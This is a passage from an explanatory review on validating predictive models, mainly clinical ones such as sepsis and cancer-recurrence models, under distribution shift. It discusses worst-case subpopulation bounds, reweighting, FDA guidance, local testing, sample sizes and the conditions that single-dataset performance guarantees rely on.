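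The outcome may also have several definitions. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of patients had sepsis, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. That range is nearly as wide as the one across the four health systems, even though the patients and the model were the same.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team behind the 2021 evaluation said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered imprecise. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from a disagreement about what the model should predict. A hospital has to settle that question before it can interpret any test, including a local one.

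Changes over time can make reweighting move an estimate in the wrong direction. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, patients' recorded risk factors had raised the prediction to 7.6%. If the ratio of actual to predicted deaths had stayed the same, about 5.6% would have died, but only 2.8% did. Better surgery and anaesthesia probably contributed, and the 2001 data contained no information about those improvements. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

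### What regulators ask for

The FDA asks for evidence from several sites, but not from every site that will use a product. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applies to manufacturers that want advance permission to modify an AI device. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA says in this guidance that test data should generally come from multiple sites that did not supply the training data.

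In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on AI devices. It recommends that labels name the study sites and generally report performance by geographic site and by the equipment that collected the data. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Manufacturers do not have to follow the recommendations in either document.

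In August 2026, the FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is working on its own rules for generative AI. Its officials discussed them with their FDA counterparts at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

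Some software will reach hospitals without FDA review, and guidance from January 2026 probably allows more AI that supports doctors' decisions to do the same (Mondaq, *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*, 2026). A hospital's own test may then be the only independent check on such software. Yet health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them first (Wong, Currey and colleagues).

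### The limits of local measurement

A good result at one hospital may be weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next. Van Calster and colleagues accept that even good results from tens of varied sites would not guarantee that a model will work at another. A 2026 review, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, adds that a model may do well at one site because it depends on patterns specific to that site.

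Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, show how a successful external validation can mislead. They studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict recurrence within five years, then tested them at the others. The table shows results for the models trained at Johns Hopkins, in patients who had no chemotherapy after surgery. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

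| Hospital | Free of recurrence after five years | Average number of liver tumours | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johns Hopkins (training) | 22% | 2.9 | – |
| Rotterdam | 25% | 2.9 | below 0.10 |
| Yokohama | 24% | 5.1 | below 0.10 |
| Graz | 62% | 1.1 | nearly 0.35 |

A developer who tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have thought they worked well elsewhere. Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration error rose with the KL distance between their patients, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Each figure comes from only 20 pairs among five hospitals, so the evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest. The distance also depends on patients' outcomes, so a hospital can't compute it until it has outcomes of its own.

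Bertsimas and colleagues found that a much simpler comparison, between hospitals' five-year recurrence rates, worked about as well. Models tended to be better calibrated at hospitals whose rate was close to the training hospital's. A hospital that knows its overall recurrence rate could therefore use it to choose among published models without collecting the detailed records that a full validation requires.

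Even that one figure takes five years to collect. By then, the hospital may treat patients differently, so the result describes how the model would have performed under the old treatment.

Small hospitals may wait just as long to collect enough cases of a common condition. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study together recorded 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months under the broadest definition, but only 19 under the narrowest. At those rates, each hospital would need nearly a year to reach 100 cases under the broadest definition and nearly five years under the narrowest.

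A model can also harm patients before anyone measures its performance, as the first sepsis model may have. Silent testing prevents false alerts from affecting patients, but it delays any benefit. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so they measured the second version while staff were acting on it. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. The team's definition of sepsis included both, so the alert may help create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. The team found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

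Single-dataset methods avoid these delays, because an analyst can estimate a worst case before any new hospital uses the model.

### Choosing where to measure next

A worst-case analysis can help a developer with a limited budget for local studies decide where to collect data. Subbaswamy and colleagues similarly suggest using the subpopulation where a model performs worst to guide further work on the model.

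Suppose the developer of the example model can test it at only a few of 20 hospitals. The analysis shows that errors are concentrated among old, tested patients. The developer asks each hospital how many patients it has in each of the four groups, which requires no diagnoses, and uses those counts to reweight the original error rates. The estimated error rate is 14.8% for the hospital with older patients and 15.8% for the hospital that tests more, so the second is the better place to start. Hospitals that treat kinds of patient missing from the evaluation dataset, such as children, should also be tested early because reweighting can't provide an error rate for those patients.

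The developer then compares the measured error rate with the reweighted one. If the hospital that tests more has the different assay, its true error rate is 20.6%, 8.4 points above the original 12.2%. The mix of patients accounts for 3.6 of those points, and higher error rates within groups account for the other 4.8. With 300 local patients, the margin of error is about 4.6 points, just enough to distinguish 20.6% from the reweighted 15.8%. The developer would then have reason to look for an unrecorded difference and to test other hospitals that use the same assay.

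The cancer study shows why unusual sites are worth choosing. Graz and Yokohama both differed clearly from Johns Hopkins in number of tumours, while Rotterdam was almost identical. Testing the models at Graz and Yokohama would have revealed the failure in Graz, which testing only at Rotterdam would have missed. However, the models did well in Yokohama, so an unusual mix of patients is a reason to test at a site but does not mean the models will fail there.

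This strategy can miss problems unrelated to the recorded variables, such as a different definition of sepsis. The developer should therefore save part of the budget for hospitals with different equipment or record systems, and for some chosen at random. Data from the randomly chosen hospitals can also be used to estimate how much error rates vary between hospitals. The hospitals chosen because they looked risky would probably make the typical error rate seem too high.

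Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer a way to decide how many patients to measure at each site. They multiply a study's expected benefit per patient by the number of future patients it will affect, then subtract its cost. In the earlier example, where existing practice had a 15% error rate, knowing the model's true error rate would prevent about 3.3 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The table shows how much of that benefit a smaller study would provide if the hospital combines the results with what it already expected.

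| Local patients measured | Wrong diagnoses prevented per 1,000 future patients |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 |

A hospital that will use the model on 10,000 patients a year can expect a study of 200 patients to prevent about 18 wrong diagnoses a year. Adding 800 patients to the study would prevent only about 11 more. At a hospital that will use the model on 500 patients a year, the 200-patient study would prevent about one a year, so that hospital may do better to share a study with similar hospitals.

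## Do the bounds predict performance in new settings?

People who favour local testing doubt that one hospital's data contain enough information about another hospital. Few researchers have checked this by computing an estimate from one dataset and then measuring the model's risk elsewhere. In the warfarin study, for example, the estimated loss on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average, but no one compared that figure with results from new patients.

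A bound can hold without being useful. For example, an upper bound of 100% on a model's error rate always holds. A good test should therefore also include how far the bound was above the measured risk, and whether ranking competing models by their bounds gave the right order. The test should also be blind, meaning the analysts make all their choices before they see results from the new setting. Otherwise they could choose the variables or the subpopulation share to fit those results.

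| Study | New settings | What the analysts already knew | Level of performance | Order of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subbaswamy and colleagues, sepsis | One hospital | Its testing rate | Close to the estimate | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, satellite images | One later period | That similar models had done well on these data | Well below the bound | Best model identified |
| Choi and colleagues, cancer survival | Three groups of patients | Some of the outcomes | Usually within the range | No wrong verdicts, but the same model was ahead every time |

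### A sepsis model at a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated their ordinary sepsis model on 10,000 patients from Hospital A, where doctors ordered a particular lab test for 11% of patients. Doctors at Hospital B, in the same network, ordered it for 23%. The researchers let testing shift while holding demographics and disease status fixed, and estimated the model's worst-case accuracy on subpopulations making up different shares of Hospital A's patients. At a share of 39%, the worst subpopulation had the same testing rate as Hospital B, so they compared the estimate for that share with the model's actual accuracy at Hospital B. The two were about equal, and both were lower than the model's average accuracy at Hospital A.

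This test was only partly blind, because the team needed Hospital B's testing rate to choose the share, though not its diagnoses. An analyst who knew nothing about Hospital B could have chosen 20% or 80%, and the estimate would have been less accurate.

Matching the testing rate also makes the bound close to a forecast. In the running example, the hospital that tests more tests 56% of its patients. With age fixed, the worst subpopulation reaches that rate at a share of 57%, where its risk is 16.1%, compared with the hospital's actual risk of 15.8%. The risks are close because the subpopulation and the hospital's patients match in age and testing rate, and because the example assumes that error rates within each group stay the same.

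The sepsis experiment therefore mostly tested that last assumption. The result suggests that error rates among similar patients were about the same at both hospitals, which is what critics of single-dataset methods doubt. But Hospital B was an easy case because it had similar demographics and a similar rate of sepsis. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the model detects such a rare disease. If the model caught 50% of sepsis cases instead of 70%, its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

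An analyst who knows the new testing rate could also reweight Hospital A's patients to match it. Comparing the resulting forecast with the worst-case estimate would show whether the more complicated calculation added anything.

### Satellite images from later years

Li and colleagues tested whether their method could be used to choose between models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, such as airports or housing. They compared four neural networks, all based on methods from 2021 or earlier. Three had been pre-trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and the fourth was based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. They estimated each network's worst-subpopulation loss on 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier, then measured its performance on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

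| Network | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for stability | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

The DenseNet trained for stability had the lowest average loss on the older images but later had the lowest accuracy overall. The CLIP-based network had the lowest worst-subpopulation loss and later did best on every measure in the table. Its lead in the estimates grew as the subpopulation's share got smaller.

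However, earlier research had already found that CLIP-based networks did well on these satellite images, and Li and colleagues give this as a reason for including one. Its average loss was originally 1.6, far better than the others, so an analyst using the average loss would have chosen it without any worst-case calculation. Before the comparison, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's confidence until its average loss was as bad as that of the worst of the others, to see whether their method would still identify it as the most robust.

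That adjustment probably helped the CLIP-based network in the worst-case comparison. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct category, so confident mistakes produce large losses. A network that gives the correct category a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, while one that spreads its probability evenly over all 62 categories has a loss of about 4.1. The figures suggest that the adjustment made the CLIP-based network less confident. In Africa, its accuracy in later years was only 38%, but its loss was 3.08, compared with 5.41 for the ordinary DenseNet. The adjustment doesn't explain the CLIP-based network's higher accuracy in later years, because changing a network's confidence in this way doesn't change which category it ranks first.

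Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more pairs of networks. In each pair, they matched a CLIP-based network to a rival with nearly the same accuracy and average loss on the older images. The two CLIP-based networks combine the same underlying networks in different proportions.

| Network | Average loss, to 2013 | Estimated loss on the worst 10% | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
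| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-based, first version | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 40% |
| CLIP-based, second version | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 45% |

The later loss was below the bound for all four networks, but the bounds were poor forecasts. ResNet-18's loss rose by 0.52 but would have had to rise by 2.21 to reach its bound. For VGG-11, the corresponding figures were 0.62 and 3.01, and the losses of the CLIP-based networks barely rose. The bounds ranked the four networks correctly by later loss but not by later accuracy, because VGG-11 had the highest bound but was more accurate than ResNet-18.

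These results are good evidence that worst-subpopulation loss can separate models that look the same on average. But every comparison used the same later period, and the better model was always a CLIP-based network, so we can't tell whether the method would also work for models that differ less in how they were trained. The health care survey discussed earlier has a similar limit, since the measure of distance to failure picked out the least stable of only three models.

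### Three groups of cancer patients

Choi and colleagues tested their method for comparing two survival models on three pairs of patient groups. The pairs, with the original group first, were breast cancer patients in Rotterdam and patients in a German study; earlier and later patients in Rotterdam; and patients in two successive American trials of treatment for a childhood kidney cancer. Their study, unlike the other two, used unlabelled records from each new group.

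For each pair, they divided the original data in four ways and tried five values of γ, the limit on how much the log-odds of survival may change. The method favoured the candidate model in 16 of the 60 combinations and deferred in the other 44. Estimates that used the outcomes favoured the candidate in every case, so all 16 verdicts were in the right direction.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an analyst who always chose the candidate would also have made no mistakes, without ever deferring. The later estimates were also uncertain. They clearly favoured the candidate only for the later Rotterdam patients, and the intervals for the other two groups included zero difference. No pair of groups tested what the method does when the existing model is better, although the team's simulations did.

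The team did not use the new outcomes in the calculation, and saved a digital fingerprint of each result before comparing it with those outcomes. But the analysts weren't fully blind, because they had already used the German outcomes to compare a different pair of models. For the other two groups, they changed how they built the models after first looking at the outcomes, though this did not change any of those groups' 40 verdicts.

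The study also tests the predicted range, without allowing for sampling error. With γ = 0.3, which lets the odds of survival change by a factor of up to 1.35, the range contained the later estimate in 10 of 12 cases. One of the other two cases required γ = 0.5, a factor of up to 1.65, and in the last case the range missed the estimate even at that value. Choi and colleagues say that this could be due to a larger shift, a poor model of survival in the original data, or chance. The 12 cases are not independent, because they come from only three new groups of patients.

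### What changes between real settings

The bounds that allow only the mix of patients to change will fail if error rates among similar patients often change too. Some of the evidence on how common this is comes from psychology. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same experiments at a total of 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from one site to predict the result at the other, where they used only the participants' recorded characteristics, such as age, income and political views.

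Jin and colleagues first computed 95% prediction intervals that assumed no difference between sites. These intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. Reweighting or otherwise adjusting for participants' characteristics didn't fix this coverage, and sometimes made it worse, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted predictions were also not consistently closer to the actual results. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

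Worst-case intervals contained the results often enough, but they were much wider than necessary. The team had also set the size of the allowed shift using data on actual differences between sites, which an analyst with one dataset couldn't do. So the study supports the view that a large enough uncertainty set will cover real shifts, but it doesn't show how to find the right size from a single dataset.

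Jin and colleagues found a more efficient method. They measured how much the recorded characteristics differed between two sites by

t = √(the average of (difference in means / standard deviation)²).

They then measured the change in outcomes among similar people in the same way, as a number of standard deviations. It was usually smaller than t, and it tended to be larger where t was larger. This suggests an interval of

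reweighted estimate ± t × s,

where s is the standard deviation of whatever part of the outcome the recorded characteristics don't explain. These intervals contained the actual result about 95% of the time for most of the hypotheses, and were much narrower than the worst-case ones.

In the running example, suppose the new hospital publishes the five characteristics from the section on random draws. Their differences give t = 0.098. The standard deviation of the loss within the four groups is about 0.31, so the interval is the reweighted estimate plus or minus 3.1 percentage points.

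That is probably too narrow for a model's error rate. Most of the psychology studies compared two randomly assigned groups. Much of the variation in such a comparison comes from the random assignment, which works the same way at every site. No part of a model's loss is stable in this way. According to the random-shift model that Jin and colleagues use to explain their findings, the unexplained change in a model's loss would have a standard deviation of about t × s. An interval of plus or minus 3.1 points would then be right only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval would need about 6 points on each side.

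Hospitals may also differ more than these laboratories did, since the laboratories all tried to follow the same instructions. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to such settings and say the pattern may not hold if one site recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. Differences like this may be why the hybrid model of Jin and Rothenhäusler gave intervals that were too narrow for several American states. The model fitted better in another of their datasets. Once they removed the systematic differences between sites, the remaining differences in characteristics were roughly normal, as they would be if many small causes had produced them.

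Tables of personal records may be especially prone to shifts in P(Y|X). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* warns that we may then learn little about one place from data on another. The researchers tested ways of adapting models to such shifts on 7,650 pairs of places, drawn from three American datasets about income, moving house and public health insurance. The number of pairs doesn't show how often P(Y|X) shifts by a harmful amount. The cardiovascular models in the previous section also suggest that these shifts matter, since differences between patients explained only about a third of the fall in the models' performance.

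Given these findings, an analyst should expect performance in some settings to fall outside a bound that holds P(Y|X) fixed, at least for models that use personal records. The bound may still be right about the part of the shift it covers, as the sepsis experiment suggests.

### How large the shifts are

We have only a few measurements of real shifts in the units that these methods use. One comes from the sepsis hospitals, where the testing rate is 11% at the first hospital and 23% at Hospital B, so the odds of a test are 2.4 times as high at Hospital B. If doctors there ordered proportionally more tests for every kind of patient, tested patients would be 2.1 times as common, and any share of 48% or less would allow for the difference. If a reviewer had chosen a share of 80% because it sounded cautious, the bounds would not have allowed for the difference between two neighbouring hospitals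 in the same network.

The cancer studies also test the bounds, for changes in outcomes. In most cases, allowing the odds of survival to change by a factor of up to 1.35 was enough to account for the later results. A limit of 1.22, one of those the team tried, would sometimes have been too small. The true changes may have been larger, because survival can improve for some patients and worsen for others in ways that cancel out when the models are compared.

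These two numbers can't be compared directly because one is about who gets a test and the other is about who survives. To set limits for a new model, an analyst needs a collection of such measurements for each kind of shift.

### Why a model got worse

When a model exceeds its bound, the next step is to find out which assumption failed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SHIFT. It needs labelled data from both the old and the new setting, so it can't replace a bound, but it can help explain why one failed.

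Write μ₀ for the model's average loss among cases with the same inputs in the old setting, and μ₁ for the same average in the new one. With P for the old distribution and Q for the new one, the total change in risk is

(E_Q[μ₀] − E_P[μ₀]) + E_Q[μ₁ − μ₀].

The first part comes from the new mix of cases and the second from changes in the loss among similar cases. SHIFT looks for the second kind of change within subgroups, because an average can hide it. Suppose the hospital in the running example keeps the same mix of patients, but the error rate for old, tested patients rises from 30% to 45%, while the rate falls from 5% to 1% for young, untested patients and from 10% to 5% for old, untested ones. The overall error rate would rise from 12.2% to 12.3%. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that the bound had held, although the model had become much worse for a fifth of the patients.

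The user first sets a minimum subgroup size and a minimum drop in performance. For each part of the formula, SHIFT tests whether performance has fallen by more than that minimum in any subgroup of at least that size. If it has, a second round of tests checks whether a shift in a few variables could explain the drop. Singh and colleagues report that the results helped them make corrections that improved performance on real data.

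In the second round, SHIFT marks a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to rule it out. With few patients, the test can rule out very little, so many variables could be marked simply for lack of evidence against them. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to check which of them is the real cause.

### Language models

Most research on how language models perform across different kinds of question has not checked whether a bound held in later use. The work most similar in aim is Uzunoğlu and colleagues' HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model performs within one benchmark. They applied it to 36 open models from 2024 and 2025, on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, but they say it does not measure robustness to shifts outside the benchmark.

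To compute it, they group the questions by how similarly the model responds to them. They then take each group's share of the questions and reduce it according to how far the model's accuracy on that group is from the overall average. They rescale the results to add up to 1 and compute their entropy, which is high when many groups have similar values. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the average summarizes most groups well.

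HARMONY is quite different from a worst-case risk. For the four patient groups in the running example, HARMONY is 0.78. If the error rate for old, tested patients rises from 30% to 45%, HARMONY hardly changes, falling to 0.77, while the worst-case risk at a share of 20% rises from 30% to 45%. The formula already gives this group almost no weight because its accuracy is so far from the average, so a higher error rate there has little effect.

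In the experiment described in the opening section, the researchers removed questions of overrepresented kinds, which modestly tests how sensitive scores are to a new mix of questions. Scores changed more on benchmarks with low HARMONY, but the researchers deliberately removed more questions from those benchmarks, which would make their scores change more anyway. They also examined how the results depended on the number of questions removed.

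An evaluator could run a proper test by combining the bounds for a fixed model in the paper on omitted variable bias with Seegmiller and Preum's real prompts from different months, both mentioned in the opening section. The evaluator would group the questions from one month's prompts, let the mix of groups shift, and publish a bound on the model's worst-case error rate. They would then check whether the bound held on prompts from each later month. This would require a consistent way to mark answers right or wrong, because Seegmiller and Preum's comparisons show only which of two answers was better.

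### A study that could settle the question

A convincing test would use many settings, and the analysts would commit to their choices in advance. Suppose 40 hospitals have records that include a model's predictions and the patients' true diagnoses. One team would receive the full data from one hospital and, before seeing data from the others, publish its choice of S and F, the subpopulation share, any limits on the odds, and the resulting bounds. A second team would hold the data from the other 39 hospitals and measure the model's risk at each. The teams could then repeat the test with a different starting hospital.

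The number of hospitals matters because a few successes are weak evidence that a bound will hold at other hospitals. If a bound holds at every hospital in a random sample, we can calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

| Hospitals tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |

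Using each of the 40 hospitals in turn as the starting hospital would give 1,560 pairs, but these would not be independent tests because each hospital would appear in many pairs. Each hospital would also need enough labelled patients. At an error rate of about 12%, an estimate from 100 patients has a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points, so a bound could appear to fail by chance.

The study should compare the bounds with three simple alternatives: the average risk at the starting hospital, the estimate reweighted to each new hospital's mix of patients, and the range from the random-shift model. If the average risk ranked models as well as the worst-case risk did, developers would have little reason to use the worst case to choose between them. The models should keep their original losses, and the study should include some pairs where the established model is better and some where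 the newer one is.

For each hospital where the risk exceeded the bound, the second team would measure how much of the increase came from the mix of patients and how much from changed error rates among similar patients. If most failures came from the mix, developers could fix them by allowing larger shifts. If most came from changed error rates, larger shifts in the recorded variables would not help, and the advocates of local testing would have the better case.

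## What a bound from one dataset can certify

Until someone runs that study, a developer who publishes a bound has to defend it by argument. Weber et al. and Najafi et al. call their bounds certificates and support the term with proofs. But those proofs assume conditions that one dataset mostly cannot confirm, so it is disputed how much they establish about a model's performance at another hospital.

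### The guarantee in full

Take the example hospital's 18.0% bound, which holds age fixed, lets testing shift and uses a share of 40%. With 1,000 patients, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and it will fall below the true worst-case risk about half the time. A guarantee therefore needs a margin. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit of 21.1%, and the claim is that

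in about 95% of the datasets the hospital could have drawn, R(Q) ≤ the upper limit for every Q in U.

The 95% refers to random variation in sampling the evaluation dataset. It does not mean that the model will stay below 21.1% at 95% of hospitals.

The claim covers a new hospital only if the evaluation population includes every kind of patient the hospital sees and the hospital's patient mix lies in U. Patients with the same S and F must have the same expected loss in both populations, and labels and measurements must mean the same things in both. The sample must be large enough for the share, and the analyst must not have chosen U because it gave a flattering result. The behaviour of the model and of the people around it must not change once the hospital starts using the model.

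### Patients of a kind never seen

Suppose 10% of a new hospital's patients are children, and the evaluation hospital admits none. Suppose also that the other 90% meet every condition, so the model's risk on them is at most 18.0%. Nothing limits its error rate on the children, so the bound for the whole hospital is

0.9 × 18.0% + 0.1 × 100% = 26.2%.

If u is the share of unseen patients and B the largest possible loss, the bound is (1 − u) × R_a + u × B. A hospital with a 20% limit could accept at most 2.4% unseen patients. If the loss is a sum of money with no ceiling, there is no finite bound when even one kind of patient is unseen.

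The model might do perfectly well on children, in which case the bound would be 16.2%. The evaluation dataset contains no evidence about whether it does, and nothing in the calculation shows that this evidence is missing. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* proves that its shifted distributions have the same support as the original, so they can't introduce new kinds of cases. For example, doubling the odds of an event with zero probability leaves its probability at zero. Bounds based on transport distances can include new cases, but only by assuming their diagnoses.

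A hospital can limit the harm by not using the model on unfamiliar patients. If doctors diagnose the children instead, with an error rate of 15%, the overall bound is 17.7%. This works for children because the hospital records age, but it would not work for patients with a rare disorder that nobody has looked for.

It can also be hard to say which patients are unfamiliar. A kind of patient that makes up 0.3% of the evaluation population has a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. With dozens of variables, almost every new patient has a unique record. The fitted model of μ still produces a number for each of them by extrapolating from patients it treats as similar, and someone has to judge how far to trust that extrapolation.

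### A mix outside the stated set

The two other hospitals in the example each differ from the evaluation hospital in one way. A third could easily differ in both ways, with the older patients of one and the testing rates of the other. Its error rate would be 19.2%, even though the error rate within each group stays the same. This exceeds the 18.0% bound because the bound holds age fixed.

The broader bound of 21.5% covers this hospital. The 18.0% figure is correct for the question it was calculated to answer, but it is no use to a buyer whose patients are older. The buyer can detect this difference by counting patients in the four groups, without knowing any diagnoses.

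### Similar patients with different error rates

Suppose that half of the old, tested patients at the evaluation hospital are frail, and nobody records it. The model misdiagnoses 50% of the frail patients and 10% of the others, which gives the same 30% error rate as before. At the hospital that tests more, three quarters of the old, tested patients are frail. The error rate for that group is then 40%, and the overall risk is 19.0% instead of the 15.8% that reweighting predicts.

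This breaks the 18.0% bound, although the disease, the laboratory and the model are unchanged. If the evaluation hospital had recorded frailty and the analyst had added it to S, the bound would have been 20.0% and would have held.

The analyst's choice of variables can break the same condition even without a hidden cause. In the laboratory example from the section on odds, where half of the patients are sick, a tested patient has a 73% chance of being sick. If doctors start testing 90% of the sick and 60% of the healthy, that chance falls to 60%. An analyst who puts the test order in S and leaves F empty has assumed that the chance stays at 73%. Thams, Oberst and Sontag point out that fixing P(Y|X) is the wrong assumption for a change in testing policy. Putting disease status in F avoids the problem.

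Changing how a label is defined has a similar effect, as with the three definitions of sepsis that gave one model three different AUCs. But the model's error rate can change by at most the share of patients whose label changes. If two hospitals' definitions disagree for 6% of patients, an upper bound of 18.0% on the error rate under one definition becomes 24.0% under the other. When the records are detailed enough, an analyst can measure the disagreement by relabelling the evaluation dataset under the second definition.

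### Too few cases, or too many attempts

A bound can be valid but too high to be useful. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems that let a model act only when its prediction looks reliable and pass other cases to a person. They calculate how many cases an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of certifying that a group's error rate is below 10%.

| Groups to certify at once | True error rate in each | Cases needed in each group |
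| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups requires fairly few extra cases, but certifying a model that is only just good enough requires a great many. These sample sizes assume that the evaluator fixed the groups in advance. They may be too small for an analyst who has to find the worst subpopulation, because the number of cases needed then also depends on how quickly the fitted μ improves with more data. A developer who fails to get a certificate may simply have had too few cases.

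Trying many sets causes the opposite error. Suppose an analyst computes 95% upper limits for ten sets, each with a true worst-case risk of 18.0%, and publishes the lowest. If the ten estimates were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one limit was below 18.0%. Estimates from the same dataset tend to err together, so the actual chance is smaller, but still above 5%. Using 99.5% confidence for each set brings the chance back to at most 5% and raises a typical limit from 21.1% to 22.9%.

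Another remedy is to hold back some data. In simulations, Priye and colleagues merged small groups into larger ones to certify as many cases as possible. Given the true error rates, their method certified 15.7 percentage points more of the cases than a simple rule that gave each group a similar amount of data. With estimated rates, it gained only 0.5 points, partly because it chose groupings that looked good by chance. The gain rose to 6.0 points when they proposed groupings using one part of the data and chose among them using another. The certificates came from a separate sample, so a poor choice of grouping could not invalidate them. An analyst of worst-case risk can likewise choose S, F and a using one part of the dataset and compute the bound on the rest.

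Neither remedy helps against an analyst who just prefers a narrow set. Someone who computes the example's bounds of 30.5%, 21.5% and 18.0% and publishes only the last has made no statistical error. Readers can tell whether this happened only if the analyst registered the choice beforehand or published every result.

### Reactions to the model

Suppose 40 of the model's 60 wrong diagnoses among old, tested patients were cases where it missed the disease and the blood test later revealed it. Once the hospital adopts the model, doctors come to trust it and stop ordering the test for patients it classifies as healthy. Nobody then finds the disease in patients like those 40, so they go untreated. If the model's diagnoses stay the same, the recorded error rate falls from 12.2% to 8.2%, and the bound seems to hold comfortably.

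Borrowers can also react to a lender's model. If they learn that holding several accounts improves their score, some will open new accounts just before they apply. The same record then describes a riskier borrower than before, so its expected loss rises. Data collected before the model's launch contains no such borrowers.

### Which conditions the data can test

| Condition | Evaluation dataset alone | Unlabelled records from the new hospital | Labelled cases from the new hospital |
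| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients are of familiar kinds | No | Yes, for recorded traits | Yes, for recorded traits |
| Their mix is in the stated set | No | Yes, unless S or F includes the outcome | Yes |
| Loss given S and F is the same | Only hints, from comparing wards or years | No | Yes |
| Labels and measurements mean the same | Partly, by relabelling | Partly, from odd values | Yes, if both hospitals label some of the same cases |
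| The sample is large enough | Mostly, though a poor fit of μ can go unnoticed | No | No |
| The analyst chose the set before seeing results | No | No | No |
| Nobody reacts to the model | No | No | Only once the model is in use |

The exception in the second row applies to the sepsis analysis by Subbaswamy and colleagues. F includes disease status in that analysis, so a new hospital would need its patients' diagnoses to check whether its patient mix was in the set the analysis used.

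Unlabelled records are worth collecting before anyone relies on a bound, but they can't show whether similar patients have the same error rates across settings. Advocates of local testing are right about this. An analyst with one dataset can assume constant loss and argue for it from knowledge of the disease and the equipment, but can't verify it.

### Finding a failure and failing to find one

Showing that a model performs badly requires far fewer assumptions. Suppose an analyst searches half of a larger dataset and finds that the model does badly on old patients who were tested. The other half contains 100 such patients, and the model misdiagnoses 30 of them. The analyst can then be 95% confident that the error rate for this group is at least 22%. This conclusion requires a random sample and correct labels. It doesn't depend on how well μ fits, on a limit for the shift, or on what other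 hospitals are like.

The separate cases are needed because searching through many groups always turns up some that look bad by chance. If 100 non-overlapping groups of 50 patients all had a true error rate of 12.2%, the worst observed rate would typically be about 25%.

A search may find nothing because the model is stable, because the fit of μ was too crude, because the cause is unrecorded, or because the vulnerable patients are too rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that an evaluator needs 2,996 random test cases for a 95% chance of drawing at least one case of a kind that occurs once in 1,000. With 1,000 cases, the chance is 63%. Finding one such patient would prove little, since a single wrong diagnosis would look like any of the other 122.

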